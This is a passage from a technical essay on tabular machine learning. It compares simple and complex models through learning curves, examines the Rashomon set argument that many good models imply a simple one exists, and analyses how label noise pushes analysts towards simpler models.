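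The learning curves for trees and logistic regression crossed on 15 of the 36 datasets, and one method led at every training size on only 14. On a census table for predicting income, the trees became more accurate than logistic regression at around 10,000 rows, but at 40,000 they were still worse at ranking people by their chance of a high income. On patent data, the curves crossed after 100,000 rows.

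Perlich and colleagues then calculated how much the choice of sample sizes could change the result on the same 36 problems. With sizes that favour trees, the trees win on accuracy 22 times, tie 13 times and lose once. With sizes that favour logistic regression, the trees win 8 times, tie 14 times and lose 14 times. Sample size probably explains part of why Lim, Loh and Shih had found in 2000 that logistic regression made fewer errors on average than C4.5, since their training sets averaged 900 rows.

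Sample size did not fully explain which method did better. The trees did best where the classes were easy to separate, and logistic regression did best where even the better method ranked cases poorly, which is consistent with label noise playing a role. But the trees' rankings were almost always still improving at the largest sample size, so some of logistic regression's advantages may disappear with more data.

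Clinical data show the difference in estimation error more directly. *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* reports how many rows each method needed on 16 datasets to bring its AUC within two points of its AUC on the full data. The median was 696 rows for logistic regression and 12,298 for neural networks.

Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, measured the accuracy gap between simple and complex models on much larger samples. The task was to predict how many claims a motor-insurance policy would produce. The simple model was a generalized linear model (GLM), a type insurers have long used for pricing. It was a weighted sum with about 600 coefficients. The more complex models included a plain neural network and TabM, a network that averages the predictions of many slightly different versions of itself.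 The loss is Poisson deviance, an error measure for counts in which lower is better. For each kind of network, the table gives the best result among several sizes.

| Training rows (millions) | GLM | Plain network | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29343 | 0.29424 | 0.29380 |
| 0.4 | 0.29284 | 0.29267 | 0.29252 |
| 2.0 | 0.29212 | 0.29118 | 0.29104 |
| 4.0 | 0.29200 | 0.29058 | 0.28984 |

The GLM does better than both networks at 200,000 rows and worse than both from 400,000 rows upward. Going from two million rows to four million improves the GLM by 0.00012 and TabM by ten times as much. If relative differences of up to 0.5% are ignored, the GLM is as good as TabM at two million rows but not at four million.

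The largest network, with 32 million parameters, reached a deviance of 0.28885 on the full data, about 1.1% below the GLM. Accidents are largely chance, so no model could remove most of the deviance, and even a small reduction can matter. Richman estimated a floor of 0.28749 by extrapolating the curves. The GLM's deviance is more than three times as far above that floor as the largest network's.

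Some complex models are more accurate than simple ones even on small samples. In Richman's data, a hybrid of TabM and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) scored 0.29282 at 200,000 rows, already better than the GLM. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case, using nine large credit datasets cut down to as few as 100 rows. At 750 rows, the average AUC was 0.673 for logistic regression, 0.677 for the boosted-tree program CatBoost and 0.700 for TabPFN-3, a large network that its developers had already trained on synthetic tables. That earlier training gives TabPFN-3 information about how tables are usually structured, so it has less to learn from the 750 rows. The ceilings on estimation error are for a learner guided only by its training loss, so we can infer little from them about a pretrained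 model.

Ordinary boosting can also beat logistic regression when there are few rows. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) had 127 graduate students train standard models on growing shares of 18 datasets, and fitted the curve error = aN^(−b) + c to the results, where N is the number of rows. The constant c is the error predicted for unlimited data, so it is a rough estimate of approximation error. For predicting whether online shoppers will buy, with error measured as 1 − AUC, c was 0.111 for logistic regression and 0.062 for boosting. Boosting needed about 148 rows to reach an error of 0.15, while logistic regression needed about 518. The values of c were closer on census data (0.091 for logistic regression and 0.079 for boosting) and bank-marketing data (0.095 and 0.074). Ding did not tune the models, so better settings could change these estimates,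 and the largest dataset had only 53,940 rows.

Most of this evidence comes from subsamples of large datasets, and datasets that were always small may behave differently. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) tested this for programs that generate synthetic data, using four small clinical datasets. The ranking of methods on these datasets agreed only moderately with the ranking on subsamples of larger ones. A learning curve from a national survey is therefore not a reliable guide to the exact training size at which one method overtakes another in a 700-patient study.

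### What a tie means

Suppose a simple model and a complex one have the same expected error after training on n rows. Setting the two sums equal gives

L₁* − L₂* = e₂(n) − e₁(n).

A complex model usually has the larger estimation error on a small sample. When it does, a tie between the simple and complex learners means that the best simple model is less accurate than the best complex one. In the loan table, the learners tie at about 4,500 rows, although the best models are six points apart.

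A simple model can therefore do as well as a complex one on a particular sample without being as good as the best possible model. A lender with 4,500 rows loses no accuracy by using the one-split tree instead of the 1,024-group table, but a credit bureau with 500,000 rows from the same population would lose six points.

More data can end a tie by shrinking e₂, though it can't change which models exist. So analysts who compare methods on a small sample and then train the winner on the full table may choose the wrong method. A tie is better evidence about the best possible models when both learning curves have flattened, though a richer class of complex models might still do better.

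## Does having many good models imply that one of them is simple?

Rudin argues that if a dataset has many accurate models, some of them are probably simple. Such an argument would be useful before starting a long search for a good simple model, because learning curves and ties cannot settle whether one exists.

Publications differ in how strongly they state this conclusion. In 2018 Rudin wrote that a large set of accurate models "often" contains an interpretable one. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), it "must" contain a simple one under weak assumptions. Semenova weakened the claim to "perhaps" in *In Pursuit of Simplicity* (2024). The theorems behind all three statements, from the 2022 paper by Semenova and colleagues, depend heavily on where the simple models lie among the complex ones.

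### Counting good models

Let F be a hypothesis class, L̂(f) the training loss of a model f, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest training loss. In symbols, the Rashomon set with tolerance θ is

{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

Using true risk instead of training loss gives the true Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the number of models in the set divided by the number in the class. For infinite classes, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts.

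The models are easy to count for a small loan table with three yes-or-no warning signs (past default, short credit history, no job) and one row for each of their eight combinations. F2 is the set of all 256 ways to label the eight rows. F1 is the set of decision trees with at most one split, which gives eight rules: always predict default, never predict it, or predict it only when one chosen sign is present or only when that sign is absent.

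Suppose that applicants default when they have at least two of the three signs. The best model in F2 makes no mistakes. At a tolerance of 25%, its Rashomon set consists of every labeling that is wrong on at most two rows. There are 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 of these, so the ratio is 37/256, or 14.5%. Three of the 37 are simple, because predicting from any single sign is wrong on only two rows. At a tolerance of 12.5%, the set shrinks to nine models, none of which is simple.

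Unlike usual measures of complexity such as VC dimension, the Rashomon ratio depends on the labels as well as the class of models. The eight simple rules have a VC dimension of 3 whatever the labels are. At a tolerance of 12.5%, their Rashomon ratio is 3/8 when two signs mean default, but 8/8 when the label is the parity of the three signs, because every rule is then wrong on exactly four rows. So a ratio of 100% can mean that all the models are equally bad.

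Another common measure is the margin, the width of the gap between the two classes around the best boundary. It depends only on the cases nearest that boundary. Two datasets can have the same margin even if a much larger share of models separates the classes in one than in the other. For example, the models might be all straight lines from the corner (0, 0) into a unit square. If the nearest cases of the two classes are at (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0), every line separates them. If they are at (0.9, 1) and (1, 0.9), the margin is the same, but only 6.7% of the lines, measured by angle, separate them.

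### Assuming that the set contains a simple model

The first of the three main results, Theorem 5, concerns what an analyst gains if the true Rashomon set of F2 contains at least one simple model. Suppose it does, and suppose that F1 is finite and the loss lies between 0 and b. Let f̂₁ be the simple model with the lowest training loss on n rows, and L₂* the true risk of the best complex model. Then each of these two inequalities holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

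L₂* − b√( (ln|F1| + ln(2/ε)) / 2n ) ≤ L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L₂* + θ + b√( ln(1/ε) / 2n ).

For the right-hand side, the best simple model has a true risk of at most L₂* + θ by assumption. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training loss of this one fixed model is unlikely to be much higher than its true risk. The model f̂₁ has the lowest training loss of all the simple models, so its training loss is no higher than the best simple model's. For the left-hand side, every simple model has a true risk of at least L₂*, and Hoeffding's inequality applied to all of them at once limits how far any training loss can fall below the true risk.

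For example, suppose the best complex model has an error of 20% and the tolerance is two percentage points. For the 32-leaf trees on 20 features, with 100,000 rows and ε = 1%, the lowest training error of any simple tree will be between 17.2% and 22.5%.

This result is useful to someone who already believes that a simple model exists, because its premise is that one does. The proof doesn't use the size of the Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the premise, since it involves true risks, but an analyst can sometimes refute it. If an exact search over a large table finds no small tree with a training error below 30%, and some complex model has an error of 20% on many new cases, the premise is false at a tolerance of two percentage points. Confirming the premise is harder, because the error of the best complex model is usually unknown.

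### Treating the simple models as a random sample

Theorem 6 brings in the size of the set. It assumes that F1 is a random sample of the models in F2, drawn before anyone looks at the data. Let R be the true Rashomon ratio of F2. One random draw misses the Rashomon set with probability 1 − R, so |F1| draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − R)^|F1|. This is no more than ε when

R ≥ 1 − ε^(1/|F1|).

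If the ratio is that large, F1 contains a good model with probability at least 1 − ε, and Theorem 5 then applies.

For 100,000 simple models and ε = 1%, the threshold is 0.0046%. Semenova and colleagues give 0.0053% for a guarantee of 99%. The figures differ because the full guarantee depends on two random draws, one of the simple models and one of the data, so it holds with probability (1 − ε)². Setting this to 99% makes ε about 0.5%, which gives the published threshold. With a tenth as many simple models, the threshold is ten times higher.

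In their experiments with trees of depth seven, Semenova and colleagues treated ratios of around 10^−37 percent as large, which is far below the 0.0053% threshold. At such a ratio, a random sample would need about 5 × 10^39 models to have a 99% chance of including a good one. There are only about 1.4 × 10^14 trees with eight leaves on 20 yes-or-no features, and a random sample of that size would have less than a 1 in 10^24 chance of including a good model. So if eight-leaf trees do well on real tables, the number of good models can't be the reason. A more likely reason is that real outcomes closely follow a few of the features, a pattern that a small tree can represent.

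Semenova and colleagues call the random sample artificial, but suggest that it may approximate how some simple classes are spread through complex ones. On the tiny loan table, the approximation is very close on average. Eight models drawn at random from the 256 have a 72% chance of including at least one of the 37 good ones. For 184 of the 256 possible labelings, also 72%, at least one of the eight simple rules is wrong on no more than two rows.

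For any particular table, however, the simple rules either succeed or fail. They fail exactly when the labeling is a parity of two or three signs, is the opposite of such a parity, or differs from one of these in a single row. In each of these cases, the Rashomon set still has 37 members, as many as when two signs mean default. So an analyst cannot infer from the set's size whether it contains a simple model.

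A Rashomon set can take up most of its class and still contain only complex models. Let the label be the parity of all three signs, and let F2 consist of the eight simple rules, the parity itself, and the 36 labelings that differ from it on one or two rows. Then 37 of the 45 models, or 82%, are good at a tolerance of 25%. None of the eight simple rules is good, because each is wrong on half the rows. If eight different models were drawn at random from F2, the draw would include no good models only about once in 216 million tries.

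The class in this example is contrived, but the researchers recognised the general problem. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), an earlier version of the 2022 paper, included a drawing of simple models bunched together in one part of the complex class, away from the Rashomon set.

### Assuming that every good model has a simple neighbour

Theorem 7 replaces the random sample with an assumption about distance. For yes-or-no predictions, a natural distance between two models is the share of cases on which they disagree. The theorem also needs a smooth loss, which means that models a distance d apart differ in loss by at most K × d, for some constant K. With error rates K is 1, because two models can differ in error only on cases where their predictions differ. (Formally, the theorem requires smoothness on each individual case, which the 0-or-1 loss lacks,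 but the argument about existence needs it only on average.)

F1, the class of simple models, covers the complex class's Rashomon set at radius δ if every model in the set has a simple model within distance δ. Suppose it does, and choose as many models from the Rashomon set as possible while keeping every two of them more than 2δ apart. Each chosen model has a simple model within δ, and no simple model can be that close to two chosen models, because those two would then be at most 2δ apart. F1 must therefore contain at least as many models as were chosen. The largest number that can be chosen is the packing number of the Rashomon set, and a larger Rashomon set generally has a larger packing number.

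From this, Theorem 7 concludes that the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as its packing number at distance 2δ. It adds that the training loss of each of them is probably within

2K × Rₙ(F1) + b√( ln(2/ε) / 2n )

of its true risk. Here Rₙ(F1) is the Rademacher complexity of F1, a measure of how well the simple models can fit random labels on n rows.

A simple model close to a good model may fall outside the Rashomon set. If it is within δ of the good model, its loss can exceed the minimum by up to θ + Kδ, but the set allows only θ. The published proof does not account for the extra Kδ, and without that step the conclusion can fail. For example, if the tolerance θ is zero and the single best model is complex, the set has a packing number of one but contains no simple model.

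An easy way to close the gap is to count only models well inside the Rashomon set, by taking the packing number of the smaller Rashomon set with tolerance θ − Kδ. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the packing as balls of models inside the Rashomon set, which also closes the gap if each ball fits completely inside the set.

### What the size of the set adds

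If every good model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one. Let f̂₂ be the complex model with the lowest training loss and f₁ a simple model within δ of it. By smoothness,

L̂(f₁) ≤ L̂(f̂₂) + Kδ.

So the assumption about neighbours is enough to prove that a good simple model exists whenever Kδ is no larger than the tolerance, even if the Rashomon set contains hardly anything else. Semenova and colleagues gave a theorem to this effect in the supplement to the 2019 version. A larger Rashomon set guarantees more such models, which matters to a lender who wants a choice of models but isn't needed to show that one exists.

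The size of the set can matter for existence when simple models are so far apart that Kδ exceeds the tolerance. K describes the worst case, and the loss may rise more slowly. In the earlier loan table with 1,024 groups, a model that departs from the best prediction on 10% of applicants is wrong about 80% of those applicants instead of 20%, so its error rate rises by six points rather than the worst-case ten. If the nearest simple model differs from the best one on 10% of applicants, a tolerance of six points is enough to include it.

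In this situation, if the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, it also contains the simple model nearest to the ball's centre. But a set can fill a large share of its class and still be too thin to contain such a ball, so a large Rashomon ratio does not guarantee that the set includes a simple model.

Rudin used balls in the 2025 version of the argument, with polynomials as the example. A ball around a polynomial of degree p contains smoother functions, and if the ball is big enough, some of them are polynomials of lower degree. One of the approximation results that Semenova and colleagues collected shows how small the ball can be. Between −1 and 1, some polynomial of degree six stays within about 0.021 of x^10, and one of degree four stays within about 0.11. A ball of radius 0.03 around x^10 therefore contains a polynomial of degree six.

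### The ratio depends on how models are weighted

Counting models gives each one the same weight, but the definition does not require this. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) writes the ratio in its general form as

∫ 1(f is in the Rashomon set) ρ(df),

where the weighting ρ is a choice. With equal weights, the tiny loan table has a ratio of 14.5% both when two signs mean default and when the label is the parity of all three. Suppose that the eight simple rules share half of the total weight and the other 248 models share the rest. The ratio is then 25.6% for the two-sign labels and 7.5% for parity. This weighting does tell the tables apart, but only because the good simple models now count for much more. To calculate it, an analyst has to know which simple models are good.

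For models with continuous parameters, even "equal weights" is ambiguous. Suppose a model predicts default when income is below a threshold between 1,000 and 100,000, and every threshold from 50,000 up gives a good model. The good thresholds make up 51% of the range on a linear scale but 15% on a logarithmic scale, although the models are the same.

Semenova and colleagues discussed this problem in 2019. Their example was a model that contains age both in years and in days, so that many different pairs of coefficients give identical predictions. As a remedy, they proposed the pattern Rashomon ratio, which counts each distinct set of predictions once. They also proved what happens to it as the class grows flexible enough to produce every possible labeling of n rows. The pattern ratio then approaches

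( number of labelings that differ from the true one on at most θn rows ) / 2ⁿ.

For a sufficiently flexible class, the pattern ratio depends only on the number of rows, n, and the tolerance, θ. With eight rows and a tolerance of 25%, it is 37/256. The ratio is therefore the same whether the labels follow one feature, a parity or coin tosses.

In ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, the ordinary ratio has the same weakness. Semenova and colleagues show that the Rashomon set consists of the coefficient vectors w with

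(w − ŵ)ᵀ (XᵀX + C·I) (w − ŵ) ≤ θ,

where X is the table of features, C is the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix and ŵ is the best vector. The outcomes affect where the centre ŵ lies but not the volume around it. Shuffling the outcome column at random would therefore leave the ratio unchanged, while destroying any pattern a model could have used.

Adding columns can also change the ratio. In a breast cancer dataset with about six important features, Semenova and colleagues found that the ratio rose when they added copies of those six and fell when they added columns of random noise. Neither addition affects how accurate the best small tree can be on new cases, because copies allow no new predictions and noise carries no information about the outcome.

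### How close are simple models to complex ones?

Because we can learn so little from the ratio, the argument depends on whether simple models lie close to good complex ones. Semenova and colleagues support the claim that they do with general results from approximation theory. One result is that any function with values between m and M is within (M − m)/(2N) of a function that takes only N values. For a risk between 0 and 1, five values are enough to get within 0.1. But the regions where the approximation is constant can have any shape, so the approximation need not be simple. Parity, for example, takes only two values, so two regions reproduce it exactly, but a small tree can't describe either region.

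Another result, closer to how trees work, applies to approximating a function by dividing a d-dimensional cube into N fixed pieces and using one value for each. The error is at most a constant times N^(−1/d), multiplied by a measure of how steeply the function varies. Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many pieces, or about a million times as many for 20 features. Enough simple pieces can therefore approximate a smooth function, but the result does not guarantee that a small number is enough.

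Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption for trees. They argue that sparse trees cover deeper ones, that trees can approximate any function, and that every boosted-tree model is equivalent to a single deeper tree. They add that shallow trees cover complex trees even better if analysts limit the depth of the complex trees to avoid overfitting. In their experience, a single tree with a depth of about five often matches boosted trees on tabular data.

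Most of these reasons do not limit the size of the simple tree. A tree may need a huge number of leaves to approximate a given function. Rewriting a boosted model as one deeper tree does not show that a shallow tree comes close to it. For example, a tree of depth ten can compute the parity of ten features, but 32-leaf trees hardly beat guessing when all combinations of the features are equally common. The point about overfitting is stronger, since a complex tree that has stopped growing early is easier for a simple tree to match. But it also lowers the standard the simple tree must meet, because F2 then leaves out deeper trees that a larger sample might support.

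Rudin and colleagues also write that approximating an already chosen complex model will probably involve a trade-off between simplicity and fit. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that every good complex model has a simple one close by. Both can be true if the trade-off is mild, or if only some of the good models have simple neighbours. The existence argument needs only one good model with a close enough simple neighbour, but assuming there is one is almost the same as assuming that a good simple model exists, which is the argument's conclusion.

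Hatwell, in *Revisiting the Rashomon Set Argument*, finds the argument compelling but objects that its strongest evidence is empirical and that a formal proof "remains elusive". The objection about proof is partly right, because theorems exist but nobody has proved that ordinary datasets satisfy their premises. Semenova and colleagues conceded in 2019 that most of the conditions are "not simple to verify". They also described the broader conjecture as a statement about the way many kinds of model interact with commonly occurring datasets, which no theorem about two classes of model could establish. Hatwell's further claim that the methods work only for sparse decision trees is too sweeping, given the formula for ridge regression and the algorithms that Rudin and colleagues cite for finding Rashomon sets of additive models and scoring systems.

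Rudin's 2025 version requires that the outcomes be noisy enough to produce many good models and that a simple class be able to represent the complex one sufficiently well. The 2018 version also required the good models to make diverse predictions. The 37 good models in the parity example do not, because each differs from the same labeling on at most two rows.

The more accurate good models are, the less their predictions can differ. Two yes-or-no models disagree only on cases where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Two models with 3% error can disagree on at most 6% of cases, while two with 30% error can disagree on up to 60%. Good models can therefore make very different predictions only on problems where even the best model is often wrong.

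## Why would noisy outcomes make simple models good enough?

Even the best model is often wrong when the outcomes contain label noise, randomness that no model can predict from the available features. Two loan applicants may have identical features, yet one repays while the other falls ill and defaults. Rudin and colleagues argue that such noise forces analysts towards simpler models even when a complex process produced the data. Noise could favour simple models by narrowing the gap in accuracy between models and by making complex models harder to fit.

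### Noise narrows the gap between models

Suppose that every label flips with the same probability ρ, which is less than one half. Take a model whose true risk on the original labels is L. On the noisy labels, it is wrong if it was wrong before and the label stayed the same, or if it was right before and the label flipped. Its new risk is therefore

(1 − ρ)L + ρ(1 − L) = (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ.

At ρ = 0.25, a model with 10% error goes up to 30%, and one with 14% error goes up to 32%. The gap shrinks from four percentage points to two because the better model has more correct predictions that noise can turn into errors.

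If the tolerance θ stays fixed, a model is in the true Rashomon set for the noisy labels exactly when its original risk was within θ/(1 − 2ρ) of the best. At ρ = 0.25, a tolerance of two points includes every model whose original risk was within four points of the best. Uniform flips therefore never shrink the true Rashomon set, as Semenova and colleagues proved in 2022 (Theorem 8), but the set stays the same if no model's original risk was between θ and θ/(1 − 2ρ) above the best.

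In the earlier loan table with three warning signs, where two signs mean default, nine of the 256 possible models were good at a tolerance of 12.5%, and none of the nine was simple. If a quarter of the outcomes flip, an average of 37 models are good at the same tolerance, including three trees with a single split. But if the label is the parity of the three signs, the same noise also increases the number of good models from nine to 37, and none of them is simple. One-split trees become good only when the flip rate ρ reaches 0.375, and by then the best model is wrong 37.5% of the time.

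The narrower gap means different things for a lender depending on where the noise comes from. If borrowers' outcomes are really that unpredictable, the better model makes only two fewer mistakes per hundred applicants. If clerks mistyped a quarter of the outcomes, the better model still makes four fewer mistakes per hundred about what borrowers actually did, so the table understates its advantage.

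In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) suspect that real datasets contain both kinds of noise. They cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in such datasets are noisy. But at least three of the five works they cite for this are about images, where a noisy label is usually a wrong annotation, so the figures are weak evidence of how random loan defaults or crimes are.

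### Noise makes complex models harder to fit

The 2023 paper describes four steps from noise to simple models. Noise raises the variance of the loss, which makes models do worse on new cases than on their training data. An analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class. That class has a larger Rashomon ratio, which the researchers take as a sign that it may contain even simpler accurate models.

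They proved the step about variance. The loss on a single case is 0 or 1, so its variance is L(1 − L), where L is the expected loss. This variance rises as L approaches one half. When the model's error rises from 10% to 30%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.21. Two other theorems cover less uniform noise. One allows some cases to be noisier than others, as long as the added noise raises every case's chance of a flipped label by the same amount. The other covers linear models and two classes with bell-shaped distributions that move closer together.

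For the step from variance to worse performance, they proved a ceiling on overfitting. In a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the true Rashomon set satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) ln(M/δ) + √( (2σ²/n) ln(M/δ) ),

where n is the number of rows, M the number of models in the set and σ² the largest variance among them. With 1,000 rows, a million good models and δ = 5%, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.21 lifts the ceiling from 6.6 to 9.5 points. A higher ceiling does not prove that models actually overfit more, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They tuned the depth of CART trees on four real datasets, kept that depth fixed, and then flipped up to 25% of the labels. The gap between training and validation accuracy widened as they added noise.

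The evidence for the analyst's switch to a simpler class is experimental. Cross-validation, repeated at each noise level, picked shallower trees as the noise increased. For boosted trees, it picked fewer trees.

How far an analyst should simplify depends on the number of rows as well as the noise. In the earlier loan table with 1,024 groups, the simple learner chose a tree with at most one split, and the complex learner made a separate prediction for each group. The table below repeats the calculation at three noise levels. Its last column gives the number of rows at which the two learners have the same expected error.

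| Noise in each group (%) | Best simple model, error (%) | Best complex model, error (%) | Gap (points) | Rows at which the learners tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1,650 |
| 20 | 26 | 20 | 6 | 4,500 |
| 30 | 34 | 30 | 4 | 10,400 |

With 3,000 rows, the complex model is better if there is no noise, and the simple one is better if there is 20% noise. With 20,000 rows, the complex model is better at all three noise levels.

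The same pattern appears when an analyst compares any two fixed models on the same rows. Noise multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2ρ but doesn't change how often they disagree. Telling which is better therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many rows as it would without noise, or four times as many at ρ = 0.25 and 25 times as many at ρ = 0.4.

With unlimited data and no penalty on model size, a complex signal is still worth learning when labels are noisy. If each label flips with probability ρ < 1/2, a model with error rate L on the clean labels has error rate (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ on the noisy ones. This rises with L, so the flips don't change the ranking of models. For example, suppose the label is the parity of ten features, all combinations of the features are equally common, and 40% of labels flip. The parity rule is then wrong 40% of the time, and any 32-leaf tree is wrong at least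 49.7% of the time. The flip rate has to reach about 45% before any such tree comes within five percentage points of the parity rule.

A little noise in a large dataset may hardly affect which model is worth using, so Semenova and colleagues are too general when they advise that analysts who suspect *some* noise can expect simpler models to perform well.

### Why simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios

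The last step of the path follows mostly from counting trees. A fully grown tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so there are 2^(2^d) ways to assign yes-or-no predictions to them. That is 16 ways at depth two and 65,536 at depth four, and most of them make bad trees. Each extra level therefore tends to add bad trees much faster than good ones.

Semenova and colleagues set out to prove that the ratio falls with depth for fully grown trees on yes-or-no features. They assume there are fewer than 2^(2^d) features, at least d of which are so weak that no tree built only from them is good. They also assume that in every good tree, each leaf gets more rows right than wrong, by at least θ times the total number of rows in the table.

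They write that the assumptions about leaves and weak features typically hold in practice, but the one about leaves is strict. At a tolerance of 5%, a tree can have at most 20 such leaves, so the assumption fails for trees of depth five or more. The published proof also has a gap. It treats every tree as good if it uses at least one stronger feature and labels its leaves by majority vote, but the assumptions imply only that trees with no stronger feature are bad.

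The experiments are better evidence. Across 19 datasets, the ratio fell as the model class became more complex. The researchers measured it for trees of depth one to seven on 14 of the datasets, at a tolerance of 5%. On six datasets, they used linear models with one to four non-zero coefficients and counted distinct sets of predictions.

This last step does not involve noise, and it adds little to the case for simple models. Before this step, cross-validation has already found a simpler model that does better on new cases. That model may still be too big to read, and a larger Rashomon ratio does not guarantee that the class contains a smaller model that is just as good.

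### More good models, and more varied ones

Semenova and colleagues also propose that noise enlarges the Rashomon set directly, without the analyst changing the model class. They measure the set's variety by its pattern diversity. A pattern is a distinct set of predictions made by models in the Rashomon set, and pattern diversity is the average share of rows on which two patterns differ. If a share aᵢ of the patterns is correct on row i, the diversity is the average of 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) over all rows, so it cannot exceed 50%.

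What they prove is that an upper bound on diversity rises with noise:

diversity ≤ 2(L̂ + θ)(1 − L̂ − θ) + 2θ,

where L̂ is the lowest training loss in the class. At a tolerance of three points, the bound is 28.6% when the best model has 10% error. When the best model has 30% error the bound is 50.2%, which rules out nothing. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that they have no lower bound, and that the link between noise and these measures rests mostly on experiments.

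In the main experiment, the researchers listed every good sparse tree of depth four or less on 12 datasets. They flipped up to 25% of the labels, with 25 random draws at each noise level. On average, the number of good trees and the number of distinct sets of predictions both rose. Diversity tended to rise on most datasets, but stayed about the same on FICO, a credit dataset, and on Bar, which records whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar. The researchers think these two were probably noisy already.

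A more diverse set does not necessarily contain a simple model. In the small loan table, flipping a quarter of the labels raises diversity from 20% to 34%, both when two signs mean default and when the label is their parity, but the set gains simple models only in the first case.

The diversity of equally accurate models can be a problem for the people affected. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes such models as common in noisy tasks like predicting reoffending. A defendant's risk score may then depend on which one a court uses.

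### A penalty on size counts for more

The path does not indicate how much simpler a model should become at a given level of noise. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculated this for analysts who penalise size. Let R(f) be the size of a model, such as its number of leaves, and λ the penalty per unit of size. On noisy labels, the analyst looks for the model that minimises

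(1 − 2ρ)L(f) + ρ + λR(f).

Dropping the constant ρ and dividing by 1 − 2ρ does not affect which model wins, so the analyst is in effect minimising

L(f) + [λ/(1 − 2ρ)] R(f).

With λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.25, the effective penalty is 0.02, so an extra leaf must reduce error on the original labels by two percentage points instead of one. The result holds for any class of models and any measure of size, as long as the loss is the error rate and every label is equally likely to be flipped.

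The invented figures below show the best tree of each size, with a penalty of one point per leaf.

| Leaves | Error on original labels (%) | Error plus penalty | Error on noisy labels (%) | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 36.5 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 32.75 | 36.75 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 32.15 | 37.15 |

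The five-leaf tree is best on the original labels, and the three-leaf tree is best on the noisy ones. The fourth leaf reduces the original error by 1.5 points, which is no longer enough to offset its penalty once the labels are noisy. Boner and colleagues prove that under noise the best model always either keeps its size and its original error or becomes smaller and less accurate on the original labels. The three-leaf tree is 2.7 points less accurate on those labels than the five-leaf tree. If the analyst sets no penalty (λ = 0), noise does not add one.

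Another theorem covers the whole Rashomon set, with models now ranked by error plus penalty. If the model that was best on the original labels scores more than 2ρθ worse than the new best model on the noisy labels, then every model the noise adds to the set is smaller than the original best model.

In the table, the five-leaf tree scores 0.65 points worse than the three-leaf tree on the noisy labels. At a tolerance of one point, the condition requires a difference of more than 0.5 points, so it holds. The original set contains the trees with three, four and five leaves, and noise adds the two-leaf tree. With little noise, the condition may fail, and Boner and colleagues expect the two sets to be very similar.

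They tested this on 23 real and synthetic datasets, and the good trees did tend to get smaller as noise increased, though their number did not rise steadily. There were 1,306 good trees in total with the original labels, 1,531 at 10% noise and 1,030 at 30%. In separate tests on recidivism and credit data, the single best tree also had fewer leaves as noise increased.

In these experiments, Boner and colleagues stacked 150 or 250 noisy copies of each dataset so that the random flips averaged out. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic of the penalty, but they don't show what happens with one small noisy sample. Boner and colleagues note that the best tree for such a sample may differ from the one their theorem predicts.

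They also consider trees with no size penalty. Noise narrows the differences in predictive strength between features, as it does between models. After they removed features that were clearly more predictive than the rest, 15% noise raised the number of features within 0.05 AUC of the best from 15 to 27, across nine justice and finance datasets with 109 features in all. On 19 datasets, at least 95% of the good trees used at least one strong feature. But many bad trees use one too, so having more strong features does not prove that there are more good trees.

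### Other kinds of noise and loss

When some cases are noisier than others, a mistake on a case with flip probability ρₓ counts only 1 − 2ρₓ times as much as it would without noise. Suppose outcomes flip 40% of the time for applicants under 25 and never for anyone else. A mistake about a young applicant then counts a fifth as much, but a complex pattern among older applicants matters as much as it would without noise. If every case has at least some minimum amount of noise, the λ/(1 − 2ρ) result applies to that minimum. The theorems about flips do not cover noise that depends on the outcome itself, such as undetected crimes, which turn a "yes" into a "no" but never the reverse.

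Noise can also affect the features. For ridge regression, adding bell-shaped noise with variance v to every feature has the same average effect as raising the penalty from C to C + v. Semenova and colleagues prove that this shrinks the Rashomon set but raises the Rashomon ratio, because the whole class of models shrinks by a larger proportion. For a single feature whose squared values add up to one, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 shrinks the set by 14% and the class by 55%.

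Boner and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with exponential loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Feature noise multiplies the expected loss by exp(v‖w‖²/2), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so noise favours smaller weights. But smaller weights don't make a model sparse, and a sum with 600 weights is no easier to read when the weights are small.

Boner and colleagues leave label flips under two other common losses, hinge and logistic, to future work. Both losses depend on how far a case lies from the boundary between the classes, so the simple formula for flipped labels no longer applies. Semenova and colleagues point out that with exponential loss, a single misclassified outlier could largely determine which models count as good.

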